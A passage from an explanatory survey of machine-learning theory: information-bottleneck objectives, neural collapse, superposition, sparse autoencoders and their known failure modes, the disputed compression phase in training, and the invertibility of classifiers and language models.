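The best code then carries between H(Y) − γ/(1 − β) and H(Y) + γ/β bits about the input. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and β = 0.5. If one label in a thousand breaks the rule, the best code carries between 3.15 and 3.50 bits, close to the label's entropy of 3.32 bits. If one in a hundred does, the range widens to 1.98–4.66 bits, so the theorem gives a much looser bound for datasets with many disputed labels.

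### The experiment with handwritten digits

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested their results on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. Their network passed each image through a layer of two noisy units, and training penalised an estimate of I(X;Z). For each value of β they trained the network 20 times and kept the best run.

Kolchinsky and colleagues found only three kinds of solution. At β = 0, Z carried about 11.5 bits about the image, and the ten digits formed spread-out clouds. As soon as β rose above zero, each digit shrank to a compact cluster, and Z carried roughly the 3.32 bits of the label. Above about 0.45, all the images fell into one cluster and Z carried no information. In theory this last jump should happen at β = 1, and they attribute the difference to imperfections in the training. No value of β produced a stage in between, such as one where 4s and 9s shared a cluster because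 they look alike.

### Changing the penalty

The jump from everything to nothing happens because the ordinary objective charges the same price for every bit. On the slope, each bit about the input buys one bit about the label, so if the first bit is worth its price, all of them are. Kolchinsky and colleagues therefore proposed squaring the penalty:

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)²

Each further bit now adds more to the penalty than the one before. The best code has I(X;Z) = 1/(2β), provided this is less than H(Y). For the bird species, β = 0.25 gives a code of 2 bits.

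In *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019) showed that any penalty that increases with I(X;Z) and becomes steadily steeper will work, including the square. When the shape of the curve is known, as it is for Y = f(X), they also gave the exact β for each amount of compression, so an engineer can aim for that amount in a single training run.

These objectives solve the problem in the first caveat, but they only adjust the amount of compression. With the squared penalty, the MNIST network produced ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. At β = 0.5, one cluster contained the 1s, another the 7s, and the third the other eight digits. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. There are 45 ways to single out two digits from ten, and if all digits are equally common, all 45 get the same score.

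Likewise, a 2-bit code for the birds could sort them into four groups of 50 species. Grouping them by colour would score no better than cutting an alphabetical list into four. Kolchinsky and colleagues make the same point about ImageNet, where grouping border collies with golden retrievers is no better under the objective than grouping them with teapots. They also consider a version of the method that penalises H(Z), the entropy of the code itself. This rules out codes that randomly discard the label, but arbitrary groupings of classes remain optimal. Preferring natural groups requires someone to supply a measure of how similar two classes are.

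### Changing the target

The theorem does not cover targets that are truly noisy. Suppose many people label each photograph, and 30% of them call a certain husky a wolf. At a small enough β, the best code separates this photograph from one that everyone calls a husky, so it keeps wolfish features, but only through their effect on the vote. A blurry photograph of an ordinary husky gets the same code if it also splits people 70 to 30. With noisy labels, the code therefore records how doubtful a label is, but not the reason for the doubt. Artificial noise, such as the common training technique of label smoothing, doesn't add even that information. Label smoothing makes every label slightly uncertain, but equally so for all examples of a class, so they still share one code.

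Adding a second target can make the code keep more information. Suppose the model has to predict both whether the owner needs a licence and whether the thing is alive. The two answers together have four equally likely values, so the best code now separates dogs, cars, cats and bicycles, which restores the information about animals. The theorem still applies to the pair of answers, though, so Z could store the pair as an arbitrary number from 1 to 4, with no separate part for "alive". Concept bottleneck models deal with this by assigning a unit to each concept.

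Richer labels can also make a network represent meaningless distinctions. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) split each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 into two at random. By the end of training, the training pictures formed 20 clusters in the network's last layer, even though the two halves of each class differed only in their labels.

### How close trained networks come to the optimum

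Most networks train without any information penalty, but their representations can still end up close to a copy of the label. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training three kinds of network on seven image datasets after the networks could classify essentially all the training pictures correctly. In the last layer before the output, the representations of pictures in the same class moved towards their class average, and the class averages moved towards being equally far apart. They called this neural collapse. In a fully collapsed network, all pictures of collies have the same representation in that layer, and it is as far from the representation of retrievers as from that of teapots.

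Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, connected this geometry to the bottleneck. They rescaled the representation to a standard size and added a little noise with variance σ², which keeps the information finite. In bits, their bound on the surplus is

I(X;Z|Y) ≤ (average variance within a class) / (2σ² ln 2)

As each class shrinks to a point, the surplus falls to zero and only label information remains. This bound covers all possible inputs, but neural collapse describes the training pictures, so Sakamoto and Sato also bounded the gap between the two. They showed that collapse can happen long after a network has fitted its training data.

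Many networks never reach full collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the 2020 measurements, the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them was about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of collapse on two image datasets and two text datasets, even after more than three times the usual training.

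The remaining variation may also have a structure that the standard measure misses. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained simple six-layer networks until the standard measure had fallen at least a hundredfold. They then randomly split each class in half and compared the correlations between the last layer's units in the two halves. The difference between the halves had grown to between 14 and 242 times its initial value. The remaining variation therefore changes as well as shrinks during collapse, but a pattern that differs between two random halves of a class is unlikely to be a readable concept.

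Yang and colleagues provide better evidence that concepts can survive. They tested a version of the licence example in a trained network by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five arbitrary pairs, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared one label. The last layer's representations collapsed into five clusters, as expected, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. They used an algorithm that had not seen the original labels to divide each cluster in two, then trained a simple classifier on the result. The classifier recognised the ten original classes in new pictures with 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the data.

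So concepts can return when a network stops short of the optimum, but the bottleneck does not guarantee this. Yang and colleagues saw the smaller clusters in two network designs, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG. The effect was also weaker when the merged classes were naturally alike. In a network trained on broad categories, bicycles mixed with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, although buses stayed apart from bicycles.

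Even where the difference between dogs and airplanes survives in Z, it may not explain the prediction. The correct output was "airplane or dog" for both, so the small gap between the two clusters probably had little effect on the prediction. Someone who finds "dog" in the last layer learns what is in the picture, but not necessarily what the output depended on. The earlier layers are a better place to look for an explanation, since the network may have recognised dogs and airplanes separately there before merging them.

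## What a narrow layer drops and what it packs together

A bottleneck with few dimensions limits a layer's width, the number of values it passes on, but does not directly limit how much information those values hold. However, the arithmetic in encoders and predictors is too simple to pack a whole input into the decimals of one number. The information a narrow layer discards therefore depends on the arithmetic in the encoder and predictor.

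### A linear autoencoder

The first premise works well for a linear autoencoder, which only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. Suppose X is a person's height and arm span, each scaled to a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them, and Z holds one number. The encoder that allows the most accurate reconstruction adds the two measurements to get an overall size. Size accounts for 95% of the variance in the data. The other 5% comes from the difference between arm span and height, which the encoder drops.

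The same rule applies with more measurements. The first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A linear autoencoder with an m-dimensional bottleneck keeps the first m components and discards the rest, and its squared error is the variance along the discarded components.

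But variance can be a poor guide to what people need. A tailor cutting sleeves would want to know the difference between arm span and height. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its whole input, and under squared error, losing a property that varies little, such as this difference, adds little to the error.

### Twenty features in five dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, added one nonlinear step to this kind of model and got a very different result. They generated artificial data so that they would know the true features. Each input x lists 20 feature values. A value is zero with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The encoder squeezes the list into five numbers:

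z = Wx

Each column of W, written Wᵢ, is a direction in five-dimensional space that stands for one feature. The representation is the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by that feature's value. The predictor rebuilds the list with the same weights:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀz + b)

Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far z points along each feature's direction. The bias b adds a constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average of

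Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ is 0.7ⁱ. Each feature counts 70% as much as the one before it. The top five therefore have 83% of the total importance, and the last counts about 0.1% as much as the first.

Without the ReLU, the model always kept the five most important features and dropped the other 15. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as every feature was active in every example. As features were zero more often, the model began to store more than five of them, in directions that overlapped. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. The overlaps began among the less important features and gradually spread to the most important ones. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

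Overlap between feature directions causes errors called interference. If two directions overlap by −0.5, activating one feature with a value of 1 adds −0.5 to the reading of the other. In the linear model, interference always increases the loss by at least as much as representing the extra feature reduces it. The ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero, so negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. Errors remain when several features are active together, but this is rare in sparse data, where most features are zero in any one example.

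### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features are stored as one number. The features, x₁ and x₂, are independent, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The encoder stores only their difference, z = x₁ − x₂. The predictor estimates x₁ as ReLU(z) and x₂ as ReLU(−z).

| x₁ | x₂ | z | Reading of x₁ | Reading of x₂ |
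|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are wrong only in the last row, where the two features cancel and z is the same as if neither were active. This happens with probability p², or in one example in 400 if each feature is active 5% of the time.

Explained variance measures how much of a feature's variation a reading captures. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the feature's variance, which here gives

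1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p)

At p = 0.05 this is 0.947, at p = 0.01 it is 0.990, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear predictor scores exactly 0.5 for every p, because half the variance of z comes from the other feature and a linear formula cannot filter it out. A linear probe is a simple linear model trained to read a property from a representation. Shi and colleagues point out that a low score from such a probe does not prove that the property is missing.

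The example also shows that the number of dimensions can be a poor guide to how many bits a layer keeps. At p = 0.05, the two features together carry 0.573 bits and z keeps 0.548 of them, so halving the number of dimensions loses 4% of the information. An encoder that used its one dimension for x₁ alone would keep only 0.286 bits.

Larger packings work in a similar way. Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Any one of them comes back exactly, but if all three are equally active their directions cancel, and no predictor can distinguish this from an empty input. To see how features divide up the space, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They gave each feature a score:

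Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and two features in opposite directions score 1/2 each. The scores clustered at a few fractions, which matched opposite pairs, triangles (2/3), tetrahedra (3/4) and pentagons (2/5). Elhage and colleagues suspect that such neat shapes are partly peculiar to the toy model.

The width a layer needs depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many exist. Suppose at most k of d features are active. A predictor that searches for the sparsest explanation of z can work with a width proportional to k log(d/k), provided the directions are suitable. A single linear formula that must work for every combination needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². Shi and colleagues explain that in both cases the total number of features affects the width only through a logarithm.

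So a narrow layer can keep information that isn't needed to predict the target. In the toy model, the linear version discards the 15 features that matter least to the error, but on sparse data the ReLU version keeps some of them. Similarly, a layer can encode a rare nuisance feature with little effect on its predictions, so a narrow width does not guarantee that the feature is absent.

The layer also becomes hard to interpret one unit at a time. In the two-feature example, the only unit, z, matches neither feature. If x₁ meant "mentions a dog" and x₂ meant "is written in French", z would be far from zero both for texts about dogs and for texts in French. Elhage and colleagues observed that units that respond to a single feature seem rare in large language models. But a unit that responds to unrelated things is only weak evidence of superposition, because a network can mix features across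 its units even when it has enough dimensions to keep them separate.

### How much trained networks pack

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers have to choose a stand-in. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A model has more than 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions. Its last step multiplies Z by a matrix with one row per token to score each possible next token. Liu and colleagues examined this matrix in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

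If a model spreads many directions as evenly as possible through m dimensions, the average squared overlap between them is about 1/m. The measured overlaps roughly followed this rule, which implies a typical overlap of about 1/64 in a layer 4,096 wide. The toy model also predicts that the error due to limited width shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Across the real models, Liu and colleagues found that it shrank in proportion to 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent.

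A matrix with far more rows than columns must have overlapping rows unless most of them are zero, so the informative result is how evenly the models spread the rows. The result concerns tokens in the final step and doesn't show how the middle layers store anything more abstract.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, looked inside networks instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, which the next part of this section explains, to split a layer's activations into separate units, and calculated each unit's share, pᵢ, of the total activity. The effective number of features is then

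F = 2^H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the shares in bits. If 100 units are equally active, F is 100. If a few of them dominate, it is lower. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the features per neuron, and a value above 1 indicates superposition.

In toy models, where the true amount of superposition was known, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it. The measure found no superposition in small networks compressed from ones trained on algorithmic tasks, probably because their inputs were not sparse. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the ratio peaked in the early layers and then declined. So the amount of packing varies a great deal with the task and the layer. But the measure relies on the serious assumption that the sparse autoencoder found roughly the right units.

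Architecture also seems to affect how much a model packs together. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicted less packing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few of their specialised subnetworks. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found this in toy versions, where models with more experts stored fewer features per dimension. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a mean interference score of 0.58 in Mamba, a language model that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every word. It interprets this score as mild superposition. These studies use different measures, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

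Some features may overlap for reasons other than lack of room. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two cases. Marine biology and abstract algebra rarely come up in the same text, so a model can reuse the same dimensions for both and tell them apart by context. The days of the week may share dimensions because the model needs to represent their order and that Monday follows Sunday. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence for the second case from a fairly small set of features with human ratings, and argues that language models align related features to share information between them. An analyst who removed every overlap as noise would lose those relationships.

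### Limiting active units instead of dimensions

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by spreading a layer's activations over a much longer list, ideally with one entry per feature. It reads the activations z and computes

a = ReLU(Uz + b)

ẑ = Da + c

The list a contains the activity of each unit, and each column of D is the direction that one unit contributes to the reconstruction ẑ. The constants b and c are biases. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

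‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which keeps most units at zero on any given input. A common variant, TopK, drops this penalty and keeps only the k most active units. In the two-feature example, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) are the units of a tiny sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder is a bottleneck with more dimensions than its input, but only a few of them can be active at a time. In a typical set-up, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, expanded the 2,304 values in a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, into 73,728 units and allowed between 80 and 320 to be active at once.

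A sparse autoencoder limits information only loosely. The choice of which 160 of its 73,728 units are active can carry up to about 1,640 bits, before counting how active each one is. The ImageNet bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues worked with about 45 bits per image. A sparse autoencoder therefore rearranges information more than it discards it, and its success depends on whether its units match the features the network stores.

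An autoencoder's designer chooses how many units it has, so that number is not a count of the model's features. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the millions of features that researchers extracted from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet as evidence that trained models use nearly perpendicular directions. The largest autoencoder used in that work had about 34 million units, but only about 12 million ever became active. Shi and colleagues note that the researchers who released a similar collection of autoencoders for Gemma warned against treating 30 million units as 30 million features, because many probably overlap.

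### Tests with known answers

Board games are one of the fairest tests because the correct list of features is partly known. A network trained to continue written chess games has to keep track of the board. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, trained sparse autoencoders on such a network and tested how well the autoencoders' units revealed facts about the position.

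| What the researchers read | Coverage of board properties | Reconstruction of the board |
|---|---|---|
| Best sparse autoencoders | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| The same method on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes trained with the answers | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The sparse autoencoders found real information about the board without any labels, and comparison with the untrained network shows that this information was not an artifact of the method. But the autoencoders missed much of what a probe trained with labels could recover from the same activations.

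Korznikov and colleagues built a test in which they knew every feature. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features and generated activations in which 20 features were active on average. They then trained sparse autoencoders with the correct number of units and level of sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some unit's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

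When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 out of 3,200. TopK, which sets the number of active units exactly, recovered 99.9% of the features, so it was possible to recover them.

The researchers then made some features common and others rare, which is closer to real data. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The method missed the rare features that superposition makes it possible to store. The test shows that a design can reconstruct data well from the wrong features, but the percentages may not carry over to language models, because these artificial features were unrelated to one another, unlike those of language.

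### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

A sparse autoencoder can also split one feature into several units. Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, where the only structure to learn was which cloud each point came from. A set of 1,000 randomly constructed units had a lower combined error and activity penalty than the best possible pair of units. As Shi and colleagues explain, splitting a feature can therefore score better on the training objective even when the data have no finer structure. Makelov and colleagues also found a yes-or-no property in GPT-2 small, an older language model, that was spread over at least ten units, each of which responded to a small and seemingly meaningless set of prompts.

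Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose one unit stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". If both become active whenever "short" appears, the autoencoder is penalized for two active units. It can instead add the "starts with S" direction to the column of D for "short" and leave the "starts with S" unit inactive on that word. This halves the penalty and gives exactly the same reconstruction.

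Chanin and colleagues (2025) found a unit in Gemma 2 2B that detected words beginning with S quite well but did not activate on "short", where a unit specific to that word was active instead. Removing the "short" unit's contribution lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6 points, while removing any other unit's contribution changed it by less than 0.5. Someone who relied on the unit labelled "starts with S" would wrongly conclude that the model had not registered the first letter of "short". Across many autoencoders, average rates of this failure, called absorption, reached about 35% on this spelling task.

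Better designs, such as Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, reduce the problem. These autoencoders have to reconstruct the activations several times, first using a short initial part of the list of units and then using longer parts, so specialised units cannot fully replace general ones. Shi and colleagues report that this cut absorption on first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 but also reduced explained variance by two percentage points.

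Training the same autoencoder twice from different random starting weights can give different units. In one comparison of two autoencoders with 3,072 units each, 94% of the units in the first had a counterpart in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, but other training objectives gave largely different units each time. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the units that reappear carry most of the useful signal, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface details. The unstable units also tended to fall within the same small subspace from run to run, which suggests that they were different ways of dividing up the same information.

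These failures don't show that the network lacks superposition. Absorption can occur even when the true features are perpendicular. The failures come from an objective that rewards short descriptions of activations, whether or not they match the units the network works with. Ivanov and colleagues add that even a correct list of features omits how the features are arranged. If a model arranges rock, paper and scissors in a triangle and puts heads and tails on a separate line, a sparse autoencoder returns only the five directions.

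### Directions that barely move

The main evidence for these units has been that people can make sense of them. Korznikov and colleagues tested how strong this evidence is by restricting what sparse autoencoders could learn. In one version, they fixed the directions in D at random values. In another, they let each direction move but kept its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. In a third, they fixed the weights in U, which largely decide when a unit becomes active. They trained everything else as usual, on 500 million tokens of text.

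| Measure | Fully trained | Held at or near random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading named concepts from single units | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a written description of a unit to predict when it will be active. An older experiment helps explain why near-random units score so well. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of BERT and asked people to look for a pattern. They found one in 80% of the sets, compared with 82% for random directions and 14% for randomly chosen sentences. Sentences that lie far along any given direction tend to resemble each other.

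Three details make the comparison less damning. The restricted autoencoders still learned their thresholds and at least one of their two sets of weights. The cosine limit of 0.8 is also fairly generous, since it lets a direction reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point. Shi and colleagues also point out that the fact-editing test distinguished poorly between the two groups at the other layers, where both scored near 0.5.

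Some tests distinguish trained directions from random ones. Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary", and tried to change its answer by editing a few units. Autoencoders with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. So training does find something that random directions miss, but a high score for readable descriptions is not good evidence of it.

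### Where they help

Sparse autoencoders usually do worse than simpler methods when people already know which concept they want. Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of detecting 500 named concepts in two Gemma models, and five methods trained on small labelled datasets did better than the units of sparse autoencoders. The units also did poorly at steering, pushing a model to write about a chosen concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting scored 0.894 and sparse autoencoders 0.165. Part of that gap came from choosing the wrong units. According to Shi and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected units with labelled examples and came close to a standard fine-tuning method, but still did worse than prompting.

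Single units can still have large and useful effects. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions in a set correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when researchers at Anthropic added a harmful intention to the prompts. Suppressing one unit associated with refusal raised its accuracy to 93%. The researchers did not report a broad check of what else the change affected.

The method has a clearer advantage when nobody has listed the relevant concepts in advance. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish two professions on data in which gender always predicted the profession, a shortcut like the hospital token in the pneumonia scans. They identified the 67 units in Pythia-70M that most affected the classifier's output. A person examined each one and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession.

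On balanced data, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Switching off the same number of random units left it at 24.4%. In Gemma 2 2B, the same procedure raised it from 18.2% to 50.0%. Retraining the final classification step on the edited activations brought the two models to 89.0% and 92.9%, within three points of classifiers trained on balanced data from the start.

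This is close to the benefit claimed in the original argument. A person read the intermediate units, recognised a bad reason for the prediction and removed it, and the predictions improved. The researchers needed no examples that broke the link between gender and profession. But that person knew what the classifier was supposed to do, and people already have a word for the shortcut it used. A simpler classifier built from 20 hand-chosen keywords reached 67.7% in Pythia and 86.7% in Gemma, the larger model, where it beat the edited classifier until the researchers retrained the final step.

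## Whether trained networks discard what the task does not need

Most networks in use, like the classifier that learned gender along with profession, are trained only to predict correctly, with no information penalty. If they still discarded information that isn't needed to predict the target, the first premise would hold for almost any good classifier. Two researchers reported in 2017 that networks do discard this information, but later work has disputed both the measurement and the conclusion.

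### A fitting phase and a compression phase

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) for every layer of small networks during training. Each input was one of 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 zeros and ones, so X had an entropy of 12 bits. The input determined the label almost completely, and the label carried about 1 bit. A layer could therefore lose about 11 of the 12 bits without harming the prediction.

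The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each unit used tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The researchers trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, each on 85% of the patterns. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over the remaining thousands of passes.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to noise in training. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each update to the weights from a small random batch of examples. Once the network fits the data, the average update is much smaller than its random fluctuations, so the weights move mostly at random. They argued that this movement tends to produce layers that carry as little information about the input as a good fit allows, and they believed that the resulting compression largely explains why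 deep networks work on new examples. In networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, however, compression also removed information about the label.

They left open whether the result would hold for larger networks and real problems. On handwritten digits, they checked only the updates, which did change from steady to noisy. They did not measure the information in the layers.

### Measuring information in a network without noise

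To calculate I(X;Z), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each unit's output range into 30 equal bins and treated all values in a bin as identical. They needed a step like this because the exact value reveals almost nothing about an ordinary network.

An ordinary network adds no noise, so the input determines Z. H(Z|X) is then zero, and I(X;Z) equals the entropy of Z. If the inputs vary continuously, Z usually does too. Specifying Z exactly would then take infinitely many digits, so I(X;Z) is infinite. If the inputs come from a finite list and each produces a different Z, I(X;Z) equals H(X), whatever the weights are.

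The second case applies to the 2017 experiment. Tanh is strictly increasing, so two different input patterns produce exactly the same Z only for exceptional choices of weights. The exact value of I(X;Z) therefore stayed at 12 bits in every layer throughout training.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how binning produces a fall anyway. A single tanh unit receives one of four inputs, −3, −1, 1 or 3, and only the last has a different label. If the inputs are equally likely, X has 2 bits of entropy and the label has 0.81. During training, the unit comes to compute roughly z = tanh(w(x − 2.3)), and the weight w grows. The table compares a small weight with a larger one.

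| | w = 0.1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| z for x = −3 | −0.485 | −0.999999999 |
| z for x = −1 | −0.319 | −0.999996 |
| z for x = 1 | −0.129 | −0.989 |
| z for x = 3 | 0.070 | 0.885 |
| Bits measured with 30 bins | 2 | 0.81 |
| Bits measured with 1,000 bins | 2 | 1.5 |
| Bits measured with 1,000,000 bins | 2 | 2 |

The unit seems to have discarded everything except the label when the measurement uses 30 bins, but nothing when it uses a million. Goldfeld and colleagues saw the same effect in the 2017 network, where the measured information approached 12 bits at every stage of training as they made the bins smaller.

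The bins exist only in the analysis, and the next layer receives the unrounded values. However, a later layer would need enormous weights to use a difference in the sixth decimal place. So the 30-bin figure describes something real about the unit, but it isn't the amount of information in Z.

### Tanh, ReLU and clustering

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and saw the compression phase again (*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, 2019, an updated version of a 2018 paper). When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the measured information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using a different method to estimate information.

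The shape of the two functions explains the difference. As its weights grow, a tanh unit pushes most of its outputs towards −1 or 1, where they fall into the two end bins. ReLU outputs can't go below zero but have no upper limit, so the positive ones keep spreading out.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in the training updates causes compression. They removed the randomness by calculating each update from the whole training set, and the tanh networks compressed just as before. They also found that compression did not go together with good performance on new data. Some networks that compressed performed well and some performed poorly, and the same was true of networks that did not compress.

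| | Worked well on new data | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Tanh network trained on most of the patterns | Tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns |
| Did not compress | ReLU network | Linear network with as many training examples as inputs |

Goldfeld and colleagues wanted a version of I(X;Z) that could change, so they added random noise to every unit during both training and use. A network that classified handwritten digits made about 50 errors on the test images without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and about 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

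In these noisy networks, I(X;Z) is finite and roughly measures how many inputs the layer keeps far enough apart to distinguish despite the noise. In a noisy version of the 2017 network, I(X;Z) rose as the representations spread out and fell as those with the same label moved closer together in Z. The compression in the 2017 experiment was therefore a sign of this clustering, which resembles the neural collapse that Papyan and colleagues later described.

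Clustering was not necessary for good predictions either. When the researchers trained the same network with a rule that kept its weight matrices close to rotations, tight clusters did not form and compression almost disappeared. Accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. The difference is small and comes from one artificial task, so it shows only that the network could do without compression.

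Later reviews mostly sided with the critics. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) cites a review by Geiger, which concluded that compression is more likely to be absent than present, and a study by Lorenzen and colleagues, who saw it consistently only in the output layer. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) calls the causal link between compression and performance ambiguous. However, *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the measure and finds clear compression phases where the standard one shows none. The new measure may track something useful about learning, but a drop in its value does not mean that the information has left Z.

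### Networks that keep everything

A sceptic might still suspect that on hard problems, such as classifying photographs, a network has to throw most of the input away. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier that can't. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

new a = b

new b = a + F(b)

where F is an ordinary stack of network layers. To undo the block, one reads b from the first output, computes F(b) and subtracts it from the second. This works even if F itself discards information, because b is still available to recompute it. The network also shrinks the image by rearranging values into more channels instead of dropping any.

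The researchers trained two versions on ImageNet. The larger one matched the 24.7% error rate of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, but needed about seven times as many parameters. The smaller one was close to ResNet-50 in size and had an error rate of 26.7%. The researchers could rebuild photographs from its last layer before classification with a relative error of about three parts in a million.

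A network can classify photographs well while its layers keep all the information in each photograph. It has to discard information only at the end, when it reduces the last layer to 1,000 class scores. The error rates suggest that keeping everything requires a larger network or lowers accuracy, although Jacobsen and colleagues thought that more engineering could narrow the gap.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the usual kind of language model, a transformer that reads text from left to right, almost certainly gives different prompts different internal states, even though it wasn't designed to be invertible. The internal state here is the vector that the model computes at the last token of the prompt and uses to predict the next token.

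The proof takes two different prompts and treats the distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because the model's operations are all very smooth functions, this distance is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. The researchers rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Random starting weights have zero probability of falling in the zero-volume set, and the researchers show that a step of gradient descent cannot compress a region with volume into it. The two prompts therefore still have different vectors after any finite number of training steps.

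They also looked for exceptions by comparing the vectors for every pair of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no two the same in any of six models. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above their threshold of 0.000001 for calling two vectors equal. They then took 10 prompts with very similar vectors, added every possible next token to each, and found no match among more than 343 billion pairs.

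Finally, they recovered the prompts with an algorithm that works through the text from the beginning, trying candidate tokens until the model's state at each position matches the recorded one. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, in an average of 28 seconds each. The algorithm needs the states at every position in a layer. Recovering the text from the last position's state alone is possible in principle, but they had no efficient method.

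The theorem treats the vectors as exact real numbers, which matters for long prompts. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so an arbitrary token takes 17 bits to specify. Its last vector has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each hold 65,536 bits. Beyond about 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share one. Most of these prompts would be gibberish that nobody types. A 20-token prompt takes only 340 bits, so it isn't surprising that short prompts each get their own vector.

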